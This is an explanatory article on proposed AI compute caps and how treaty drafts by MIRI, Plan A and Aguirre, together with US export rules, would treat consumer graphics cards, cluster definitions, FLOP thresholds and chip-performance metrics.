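# Restrictions on consumer GPUs and personal computing hardware under AI compute caps

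## Graphics cards, AI chips and proposals to cap computing power

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones to draw computer games. Chips of the same family now train and run most advanced AI, so a policy aimed at AI laboratories could also affect people who play games, render films or mine cryptocurrency at home. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power someone may use to train AI, or on how much hardware they may hold without monitoring. People who want to stop or slow the development of advanced AI have proposed several such caps, none of which is law.

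Three proposals matter most for private owners of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and inspects large groups of chips. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries take joint control of the chip supply and move AI chips into data centres that each can audit. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for hard worldwide limits on the computation used to train and run AI.

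Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Existing law restricts exports. American firms have needed permission to export certain consumer GPUs since October 2023, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). The rule does not limit what people in the United States may buy or own.

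### Why one chip serves games and AI

A game stores its world as a mesh of triangles. When the player turns, the computer multiplies the position of every corner by a four-by-four grid of numbers, and repeats this for each new frame, dozens of times a second. Then it works out a colour for each of the 8.3 million pixels on a 4K screen. Almost none of these calculations depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does them faster than a chip with a few sophisticated ones.

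A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of grids of numbers, called weights, that are much larger than the grids used in graphics. The computer turns a question into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by one grid after another, with some simpler steps in between, and converts the result into an answer. Like graphics, this requires multiplication and addition in bulk.

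Graphics and AI computing have grown closer over time. NVIDIA, an American company, leads both markets. Its GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card has 21,760 general-purpose cores and 680 Tensor Cores, which specialise in multiplying grids of numbers. Games use the Tensor Cores too. A feature called DLSS draws part of the picture in the ordinary way and has a neural network fill in the rest, which NVIDIA says is most of the pixels. Another, the Neural Radiance Cache, trains tiny neural networks on a scene's lighting while the player moves through it. A law that banned training AI on home computers without setting a minimum size would therefore apply to this lighting feature.

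### FLOP, precision, training and inference

The proposals count computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes about two billion FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. (Data sheets usually write it FLOPS, which is easy to mistake for the plural of FLOP.) An RTX 5090 can reach 209.5 trillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so at best it finishes that multiplication in about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

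Numerical precision is the number of bits (ones and zeros) that a chip uses for each number. With 32 bits, pi comes out as 3.1415927. With 16 it is 3.140625, and with 8, in one common format, 3.25. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of this rounding, and shorter numbers take less time and memory, so one card has several speeds. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, double its 16-bit speed. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion on its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page, sixteen times the 16-bit speed, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. A cap in FLOP/s therefore means very little unless it specifies the precision. The US export rules deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length.

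Training is the process that sets a network's weights: the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, nudges the weights, and repeats. Inference is the use of the finished network, as when a chatbot writes a reply. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference at two FLOP per weight for every token that the model reads or writes. Take a small language model with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text:

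- Training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or more than seven years for one RTX 5090 at full speed.
- Writing a 500-token answer: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 = 8 × 10¹² FLOP, or about four hundredths of a second of arithmetic on the same card.

Training the model takes six billion times as much computation as generating the answer. A gaming PC can comfortably run a model that its owner could never have trained on it, which is a large part of why the proposals concentrate on training.

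### An H100 beside a gaming card

The H100 is NVIDIA's best-known data-centre chip. NVIDIA has since released faster ones, but the H100 remains the standard for comparison because MIRI's draft counts hardware in H100-equivalents. The RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's current flagship for gamers. The H100 figures below come from NVIDIA's specification for the SXM version, which plugs into a dedicated server board. The specification lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, but this assumes sparsity, which doubles the figure. The fair comparison with the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion is therefore about 990 trillion.

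| | H100 (SXM) | GeForce RTX 5090 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, no sparsity | about 990 trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s | 4.7 |
| Accelerator memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 2.5 |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Direct link to other GPUs | NVLink, 900 GB/s | none | n/a |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 575 W | 1.2 |

Five of the best gaming cards slightly outdo one H100 in raw arithmetic. Other estimates are similar. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times most consumer PC hardware. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank IAPS, forecast that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer ones in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. Alexander suggests a larger gap in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he defends Plan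 A by calling AI chips very different from normal consumer hardware and asks whether anyone could combine hundreds of smaller chips to equal one H100. Hundreds may be right for phones and cheap laptops, but it is far too high for a high-end gaming PC.

His claims are stronger on hardware features other than arithmetic speed. The amount of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the GPU, determines how large a model fits. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 140 GB, so it needs two H100s or five RTX 5090s. Compressed to 4 bits, it still needs 35 GB, slightly more than one RTX 5090 holds and less than half of an H100's memory. Memory speed matters because a chip writing text for a single user has to read all the weights again for each token. The 8-billion-weight model in the example above takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, so the RTX 5090 can write at most about 112 tokens a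 second and the H100 about 209, regardless of their arithmetic speed.

Links between chips matter most for training, because a large training run spreads one model over many chips that must constantly exchange results. The H100 has NVLink for this, but NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 as having no NVLink, so gaming cards like it have to exchange data through the computer's ordinary PCIe slots. On an H100, the current generation of PCIe carries 128 GB/s, about a seventh of NVLink's rate. Adding up the FLOP/s of a stack of gaming cards therefore overstates how fast they can train a single large model.

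Cooling is a less important difference. The RTX 5090 has its own fans and fits in a desktop case. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* data sheet, which describes a version of the H100 on an ordinary plug-in card, lists a passive heatsink. The card has no fan, so the server has to push air through it whenever it runs. Data-centre chips work around the clock in rows, and cooling a whole row is simpler than cooling each card separately.

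The RTX 5090 gaming card launched at $1,999, which made each unit of 16-bit speed less than a third as expensive as on an H100. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. In September 2026, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* reported that the cheapest American listings were above $5,000, and by mid-November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found prices starting at $6,599. At that price, a unit of 16-bit speed costs almost exactly what it cost on an H100 in 2025. Gamers are already competing with data centres for the same chips, even though no cap is in force.

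### Why advocates want to control hardware

Aguirre's argument starts from the difficulty of controlling software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, send across a border or change in a minute. Chips, however, must be made in factories, and very few factories can make good ones. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines that, as MIRI points out, only ASML builds. CNAS (2026) judged that chip production was overtaking electricity as the tightest limit on AI computing. If that is right, whoever controls the output of a few plants controls how fast AI computing can grow.

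Chips are also easier to find than programs. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in enormous data centres that use a power plant's worth of electricity, and most of the others can be found through manufacturers' customer records. Aguirre describes chips with built-in restrictions, including some that stop after a licensed amount of computation until the regulator renews the licence, and others that connect only to chips on an approved list.

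These measures work better for data centres than for homes. TSMC also makes the RTX 5090's chip, so a government that controlled the factory could restrict gaming cards as easily as AI chips. Cards already sold would be harder to find, because a single card draws less power than a kettle and the manufacturer often doesn't know who bought it from the shop. The 98.5% estimate is for AI chips and comes from the plan's own designers.

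### Three kinds of cap

A cap on training runs limits the total FLOP used to train one model. MIRI's draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²², while Aguirre would start with a ceiling of 10²⁷ and also limit how fast a finished model may run. One RTX 5090 at full speed would need about 150 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would not affect anyone training a model on a gaming PC. The same card would reach the 10²² approval threshold in about a year and a half, and a hobbyist who rented eight H100s over the internet could reach it in roughly two weeks at peak speed, or perhaps a month at realistic speeds. Under MIRI's draft, that hobbyist would have to report the run and wait for permission.

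A cap on hardware held limits how many chips someone may possess, so that the cap on training can be enforced. An outsider cannot easily see what a computer is calculating, but an inspector can count chips and watch the buildings they are in. MIRI's draft would allow more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place only inside a monitored facility. A private person could break this kind of cap just by keeping enough machines at home. If the rule treats graphics cards as AI chips, a rack of cards that renders cartoons would count the same as one that trains a chatbot. One RTX 5090 is about a fifth of an H100-equivalent, and MIRI says it chose its thresholds to exclude most household and personal use, though that would not exclude the owner of a large mining operation. The margin also shrinks as hardware gets faster. Aguirre concedes that his own limits would come to cover smaller and smaller clusters,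 and eventually perhaps individual GPUs.

A cap on chip production applies to factories. Buyers have no rules to follow or forms to fill in, but they face higher prices or shortages. This can affect anyone who wants a new computer, including people who have never trained a model or owned more than one graphics card. Plan A limits the production of AI chips from the start and keeps similar limits on consumer hardware in reserve. If the output of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander says that people would keep the laptops and phones they already had and would not need a licence to buy new ones, though they might pay a tax.

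## Limits on how many chips one person or site may hold

The best-known limit on private hardware comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development. They want governments to gather the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs where international observers can monitor it. They suggest a threshold of "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" and would make it illegal to keep nine in a garage without monitoring.

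*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, identifies the chip as the H100 and puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more. The book and the page both put "say" before the number eight, and neither gives a calculation for it.

MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies hosts a version with the same limit, and both versions mention that officials might later have to lower it to eight. The bigger difference is that the eight-chip limit applies to a person, while the 16-chip limit applies to a group of chips, whoever owns them.

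### Eight H100s are not eight gaming cards

Some hobbyists own eight graphics cards, which is what people tend to picture when they hear "eight GPUs." Mascorro (2025), in *Building an Efficient GPU Server with NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090s/5090s*, explains how to put eight gaming cards in one machine to train and run AI models locally. With RTX 5090s, such a machine reaches 1,676 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, equal to 1.7 H100s, and has 256 GB of memory, equal to 3.2 H100s. Its owner would be well under both ceilings. Matching the computing speed of eight H100s takes 38 RTX 5090s.

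Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, correctly describes the proposed limit as eight of the most powerful GPUs available in 2024, at a time when the largest training runs use tens of thousands. A law that said only "eight GPUs" would justify the misreading, because it would treat a ten-year-old gaming card like an H100. It would also become looser every time NVIDIA released a faster data-centre chip. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids both problems.

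### What counts as a cluster

MIRI's draft requires governments to register and monitor covered chip clusters. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues put an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the capacity limit is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s. This equals 253,184 in total processing performance, the US export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length. The memory limit is 16 × 80 GB, or 1,280 GB.

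Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They work together on a job over a network, at any speed.

Home internet is slower than the 25-gigabit threshold, so two neighbours with gaming PCs do not form a cluster merely by being online. Three servers with eight H100s each count as a cluster if they are in the same building, and so does every supercomputer.

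The memory limit is recent. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, April 2026) describes a loophole in the original definition, which counted only computing capacity. Someone could spread a secret training run over many small sites, each below the threshold. This was already illegal, but an inspector who found one site could not easily prove what it was for. MIRI's simulations suggest that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites.

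MIRI had data-centre chips in mind, but the change restricts gaming cards more, because they have a lot of memory for their speed. The capacity limit alone would let someone keep 75 RTX 5090s in one place, and the memory limit reduces that to 40. Most people would still run out of money or electricity before they broke the rule. At November's lowest price of $6,599 each, the 41 cards needed to break it would cost about $270,000, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares say nine H100s cost. Even 40 cards would draw 23 kilowatts at full power, about all that a 100-amp British household supply can deliver, not counting the computers they run in.

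The wording leaves some doubt about this. MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", usually the name of a stacked type found on data-centre chips, whereas the RTX 5090 uses a type called GDDR7. The definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which would naturally include both. If negotiators chose the narrower meaning, the limit for RTX 5090s would go back to 75. The broader meaning would also require them to decide how to treat computers whose processor and graphics share one pool of memory. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 GB, and three of them at that size hold more than 1,280 GB, although each has less than a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed.

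Chips that share a location can count as a cluster even if they have different owners. If 41 gamers each brought an RTX 5090 to a tournament, the cards would form a cluster for the weekend, as would 41 boxed cards in a shop's stockroom. This is true only if gaming cards count as AI chips, a term whose definition Scher and colleagues leave partly to a future annex. They clearly don't intend to cover such cases, but they write in their notes that any chips someone could configure for AI need monitoring once they exceed the threshold, so the treaty would need an exemption.

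Someone with ten H100s at home and ten more in an office across town would exceed Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight but apparently not MIRI's limit of 16, as long as the two sets never worked together. MIRI's draft does, however, forbid splitting up a cluster to escape the rule.

### What happens above and below the line

Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would give the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was and accept inspectors, who would check that it was doing only permitted AI work or non-AI work.

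The owner of a smaller collection might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, since people already use rented computers over the internet. Their argument is reasonable for a university laboratory but weak for an esports arena, because the arena's cards have to be inside the machines that people play on.

Below the threshold, owners could keep their chips without registering them, as long as they did not use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales of more than one H100-equivalent (five RTX 5090s), in case private buyers were assembling a cluster. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they chose not to require registration of every such chip and sale.

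The treaty text is stricter than the notes. It requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, with no minimum quantity. If that wording were kept, selling one used H100 to a friend could need official approval. The text also treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. These rules could affect people who repair graphics cards for a living, if they cover that work.

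### What owners could train

A person can obey the hardware limit and still break the training limits. Besides the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ban above 10²⁴, the draft sets a third threshold, at 10²³, for post-training. Post-training normally means further training of a model that already has its basic abilities, for example to make it better at following instructions, but the draft also applies the term to any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the many powerful models already downloaded, but they want to prevent large changes to those models.

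Hobbyists would seldom come near the approval threshold. As a rule of thumb, further training takes six FLOP per weight per token, or 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model with 70 billion weights. Training such a model on all of Dickens's novels, roughly six million tokens, to make it write like him would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about one four-thousandth of the threshold. A model of this size could be trained on about 24 billion tokens before reaching the threshold, and on about 240 billion before reaching the post-training ban.

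Anyone crossing 10²² would have to submit all their code and training data, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an official list. The agency could later order a pause. It could also grant exemptions or easier approval for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A company might tolerate these requirements, but 10²² would probably be the practical limit for a hobbyist or a three-person laboratory.

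How quickly a machine reaches these lines depends on its utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure. For 16 H100s at 16 bits:

16 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is the largest cluster that anyone could legally keep unmonitored. Over a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, it does about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for other hardware.

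| Hardware | FLOP per year | Approval needed above 10²² | Post-training ban above 10²³ | Training ban above 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 RTX 5090 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 3.8 years | 38 years | 380 years |
| 40 RTX 5090s | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 weeks | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| 8 H100s | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10²³ | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |

The row for 40 gaming cards is optimistic because the cards lack the fast links needed to reach 40% utilization on one large model. The owner of a single card is safe under any reasonable assumptions.

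Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for 16 H100s, with 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Using 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the counted total, because the draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The hardware limit therefore slows a forbidden run but does not make it impossible. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a run of 730 days would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected.

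### Why the numbers are so low

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low only stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects. They therefore see little point in working out exactly how large a private cluster can be before it becomes dangerous.

This is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but it does not determine how large the margin should be. On its own, the argument supports a limit of four chips, or one, as well as it supports eight. It also depends on the assumption that a cluster somewhat above the limit has a real chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Someone who thinks dangerous AI will always need tens of thousands of chips can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the stakes and still see no reason to regulate the H100s in someone's garage.

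MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not add substantially to the risk of catastrophe, and it says that a threshold set too low would waste a great deal of value. But nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI requires. Researchers can predict how a model's error on test data falls as training grows, but they can't reliably tell from that error whether the model will have abilities such as doing AI research. The prediction also assumes fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

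A limit of 16 chips fits those thresholds, since it makes a run of 10²⁴ FLOP take years. It also affects few individuals. Scher and colleagues remark that nobody would exceed it by owning a few old games consoles. Universities are the institutions closest to the limit. MIRI says that a well-funded laboratory's cluster has about 16 H100s. One more server could put such a laboratory over the limit.

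A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes in its post on the thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

A commenter on MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. The commenter thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. No government could police computing on that scale, so the commenter would design a plan that did not depend on policing it. The example is extreme, but the same problem applies to 16 chips. If inspectors cannot find small clusters, the rule mainly restricts people who would have obeyed it anyway. It still has some use,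 because whoever finds an illegal cluster by accident, or hears about it from an employee, can act without first proving what its owner was training.

### The objection that 16 is needlessly low

One critic of the draft objected that 16 chips are nowhere near enough to be dangerous. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had caused no catastrophe. Suppose that each H100 does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that utilisation is 50%. Then 16 of them would need

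5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,980 years, to repeat such a run. The critic proposed a looser standard, under which an unmonitored cluster should need about 50 years to match the frontier even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. That gives a limit of about 64 H100s.

MIRI replied that the critic had used the wrong threshold. Its draft is meant to stop private clusters from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, and the frontier run in the critic's example is 500 times larger. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which halves the training times. Together, these changes reduce the training time in the example from 1,980 years to about two.

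The critic's arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about the training ban. Anyone who accepts a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP should find 16 chips generous, because a limit that kept an unmonitored cluster from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP for 50 years would be less than one H100. There is no reason to accept the ban for someone who thinks models as large as the critic's example are safe.

MIRI sets its ban so low mainly because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because it thought then-current frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. A secondary reason is that algorithms improve, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, algorithmic progress would use up the critic's tenfold allowance in about two years, and MIRI expected the treaty to take one or two years just to come into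 force. The critic's number therefore depends on the treaty's research restrictions working well, as does MIRI's, though MIRI's leaves a larger margin.

Raising the limit to 64 would do almost nothing for people at home, since 64 H100s cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. It would help university laboratories, small companies, and anyone who owned between 41 and 160 top gaming cards, such as a rendering studio.

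### Higher caps and plans without a personal ceiling

Aguirre would leave private owners much more room. The example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running an AI at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. American companies and others operating in the country would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Clusters with fast internal links and a capacity of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. Reaching that capacity would take almost 4,800 RTX 5090s, and gaming cards lack the fast links.

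Aguirre's way of counting could still affect hobbyists, because it adds the computation that produced the original model to whatever computation a later user uses to adjust it. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and someone spends an evening fine-tuning it on a gaming PC. The result has a training total of slightly more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the registration threshold. Whether the hobbyist would have to register depends on whether the rule applies to the new run or to the total, and Aguirre's example does not settle this. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by counting only the further training.

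Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published an earlier treaty draft in 2023. Like MIRI's draft, it bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it starts regulating them at 10²¹, a tenth of MIRI's threshold. It sets no numerical limit on hardware. Governments would report "large concentrations" of advanced chips to international authorities, but the draft does not define "large". It counts FLOP in 32-bit operations, an odd choice because most AI training uses numbers with fewer bits.

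Miotti and Wasil's draft would require governments to prohibit the possession and use of any AI system above the 10²⁴ FLOP line, as well as its development. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A person with a copy on a home computer would be breaking the law even if they had never trained anything. By contrast, MIRI's draft explicitly lets people go on using models from before the treaty.

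The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan's rules apply to the industry, and it sets no limit on how many chips an individual may hold. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers of AI chips and the data centres that host them would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would have to resist cyberattacks, and software in their chips would eventually let either the United States or China stop them from running.

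Alexander gives Google as an example of a customer, but his list includes no minimum purchase, so someone who bought a single used H100 might have to register under Plan A. MIRI's draft would let the same person keep 16 H100s without registering, but it could be stricter than Plan A on gaming cards. A hundred RTX 5090s in a warehouse would be a covered cluster under MIRI's draft if they count as AI chips, while Plan A would not initially regulate them.

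## How a rule tells a graphics card from an AI chip

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers AI chips, so it applies to a room full of gaming cards only if those cards count as AI chips. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website defines AI chips as specialised chips designed primarily for AI, which would exclude a gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090. But it also lists GPUs as an example, without limiting this to any kind of GPU, and says the term may include hardware built for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it, so the same card could also count as an AI chip.

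The definition also lists NPUs, the small AI processors in recent phones and laptops. Microsoft requires any laptop with its Copilot+ label to have an NPU that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second, about a fiftieth of an H100's speed. Taken literally, the draft would count 800 of these laptops in one office building as a covered chip cluster. MIRI obviously doesn't intend this, and the planned annex on the definition would have to exclude such machines.

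One of the drafters has conceded that the best consumer GPUs are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. NVIDIA also sells desktop cards for AI, many of them within a factor of three of its data-centre chips. The drafter expects the treaty to control these desktop cards, but holds this view weakly because a technical body would decide. The drafter thinks the world could tolerate a ban on top consumer GPUs, but a ban on ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible.

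The annex would therefore need a line between a good laptop and a data-centre chip, and gaming cards occupy most of that range. American officials have faced a similar problem since October 2022, when they began restricting exports of AI chips to China. Their rules have used most of the possible dividing lines, and NVIDIA has designed products to fit several of them.

### Peak performance

The US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, and MIRI's draft borrows the formula:

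TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Data sheet speeds already include both operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Speeds that assume sparsity don't count. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

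A gaming card can have different TPPs at different precisions, and the US rules use the highest. For the RTX 5090 that comes from 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second, or 1,676 trillion without sparsity:

1,676 × 4 = 6,704

The card has 42% of an H100's TPP but only 21% of its 16-bit speed, because the card's TPP is calculated from its 4-bit arithmetic. 4-bit arithmetic is useful mainly for running finished models, so TPP overstates what the card could contribute to training.

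The US threshold for the strictest controls is a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, is just above it at 4,992. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022, less than two and a half years after the A100, also exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of about 5,285.

A TPP threshold covers any chip whose theoretical speed is high enough, whatever its owner uses it for. TPP does not measure memory or the links between chips. A manufacturer can get a chip below the threshold by disabling part of it or slowing it down.

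### Thresholds that ordinary computers outgrew

Export control thresholds have become outdated before. In the 1990s officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which also gave more credit for longer numbers. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia. By 1999 desktop machines were fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple made a television commercial that surrounded its Power Mac G4 with tanks and called it a supercomputer. In 2000 Japan put export controls on the PlayStation 2 because its graphics hardware could in principle help to guide a missile.

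President Clinton raised the American limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. That was 27 times the 1996 limit, and a current smartphone easily exceeds it. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

Some old thresholds are still in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that covered the RTX 4090, reprints a notice about extra licensing for microprocessors that perform 5 billion FLOP/s or more. An RTX 5090 is about 40,000 times faster than that. The old threshold does little harm because the extra requirement applies only to military uses and military buyers. A compute cap would apply to everyone, so an outdated threshold would matter much more.

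Raising the threshold, the usual remedy, would also be harder to accept under a compute cap. Export officials could keep raising the MTOPS limit because they mainly wanted to stay ahead of what a foreign buyer could get elsewhere. Supporters of a compute cap think a certain amount of computing power is dangerous no matter how common it becomes. If gaming cards reach that amount, raising the threshold defeats the purpose of the cap, and keeping it where it is puts ordinary gamers under the treaty.

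### Links between chips

The first US rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded the 4,800 performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. This was a sensible way to separate the two markets, because large training runs need fast links and games don't. The RTX 4090 has no NVLink and exchanges data through a PCIe slot at 64 GB/s, so the rule didn't restrict it despite its speed.

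NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800 for China, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s and nearly all their AI speed intact. The National Law Review reported that the 2023 rule dropped the link test. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes were also meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips to match the power of one restricted chip. Without the link test, only the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed mattered, and it was about 10% over the limit. The controls reached a gaming card largely because officials were closing a loophole for data-centre chips.

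A test based on link speed would still suit gamers better than most alternatives. But a cluster with slow links is less efficient, not unusable, and a manufacturer can slow the links without changing the rest of the chip. A test that exempted every chip with slow links would therefore also exempt a large cluster of H800s.

### The consumer exception and the cards made to fit it

The 2023 rule sets looser controls on a chip if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Such a chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled but can qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes this as an exception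 for consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities, though it also covers some slower data-centre chips.

To use the exception for a shipment to China, the exporter has to notify the government, which takes 25 days to review the request with other agencies. If nobody objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship the cards. The government can refuse, so a company planning to sell hundreds of thousands of gaming cards cannot count on the exception.

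NVIDIA chose to make cards that didn't need permission. The RTX 4090D, which it released in China in December 2023, has 14,592 general-purpose cores instead of 16,384, and a TPP of about 4,708. Removing cores also makes games slower. For the RTX 5090D, in January 2025, NVIDIA kept all 21,760 cores and slowed the AI arithmetic. It advertised 2,375 trillion operations a second in place of 3,352 trillion, which works out as

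2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

This is 50 points below the limit. The card still ran games almost as well as the original, so a rule based on TPP need not affect gamers much if the manufacturer can throttle AI work separately. The fastest card on sale will also tend to be just under the limit, wherever it is set.

### Performance per chip area

A buyer can get around a limit on each chip's speed by ordering more chips. The 2023 rule tries to address this with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19. If a manufacturer cut it into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of less than 4,800 but the same density as before. The strictest controls therefore also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and lighter controls begin at a density of 3.2.

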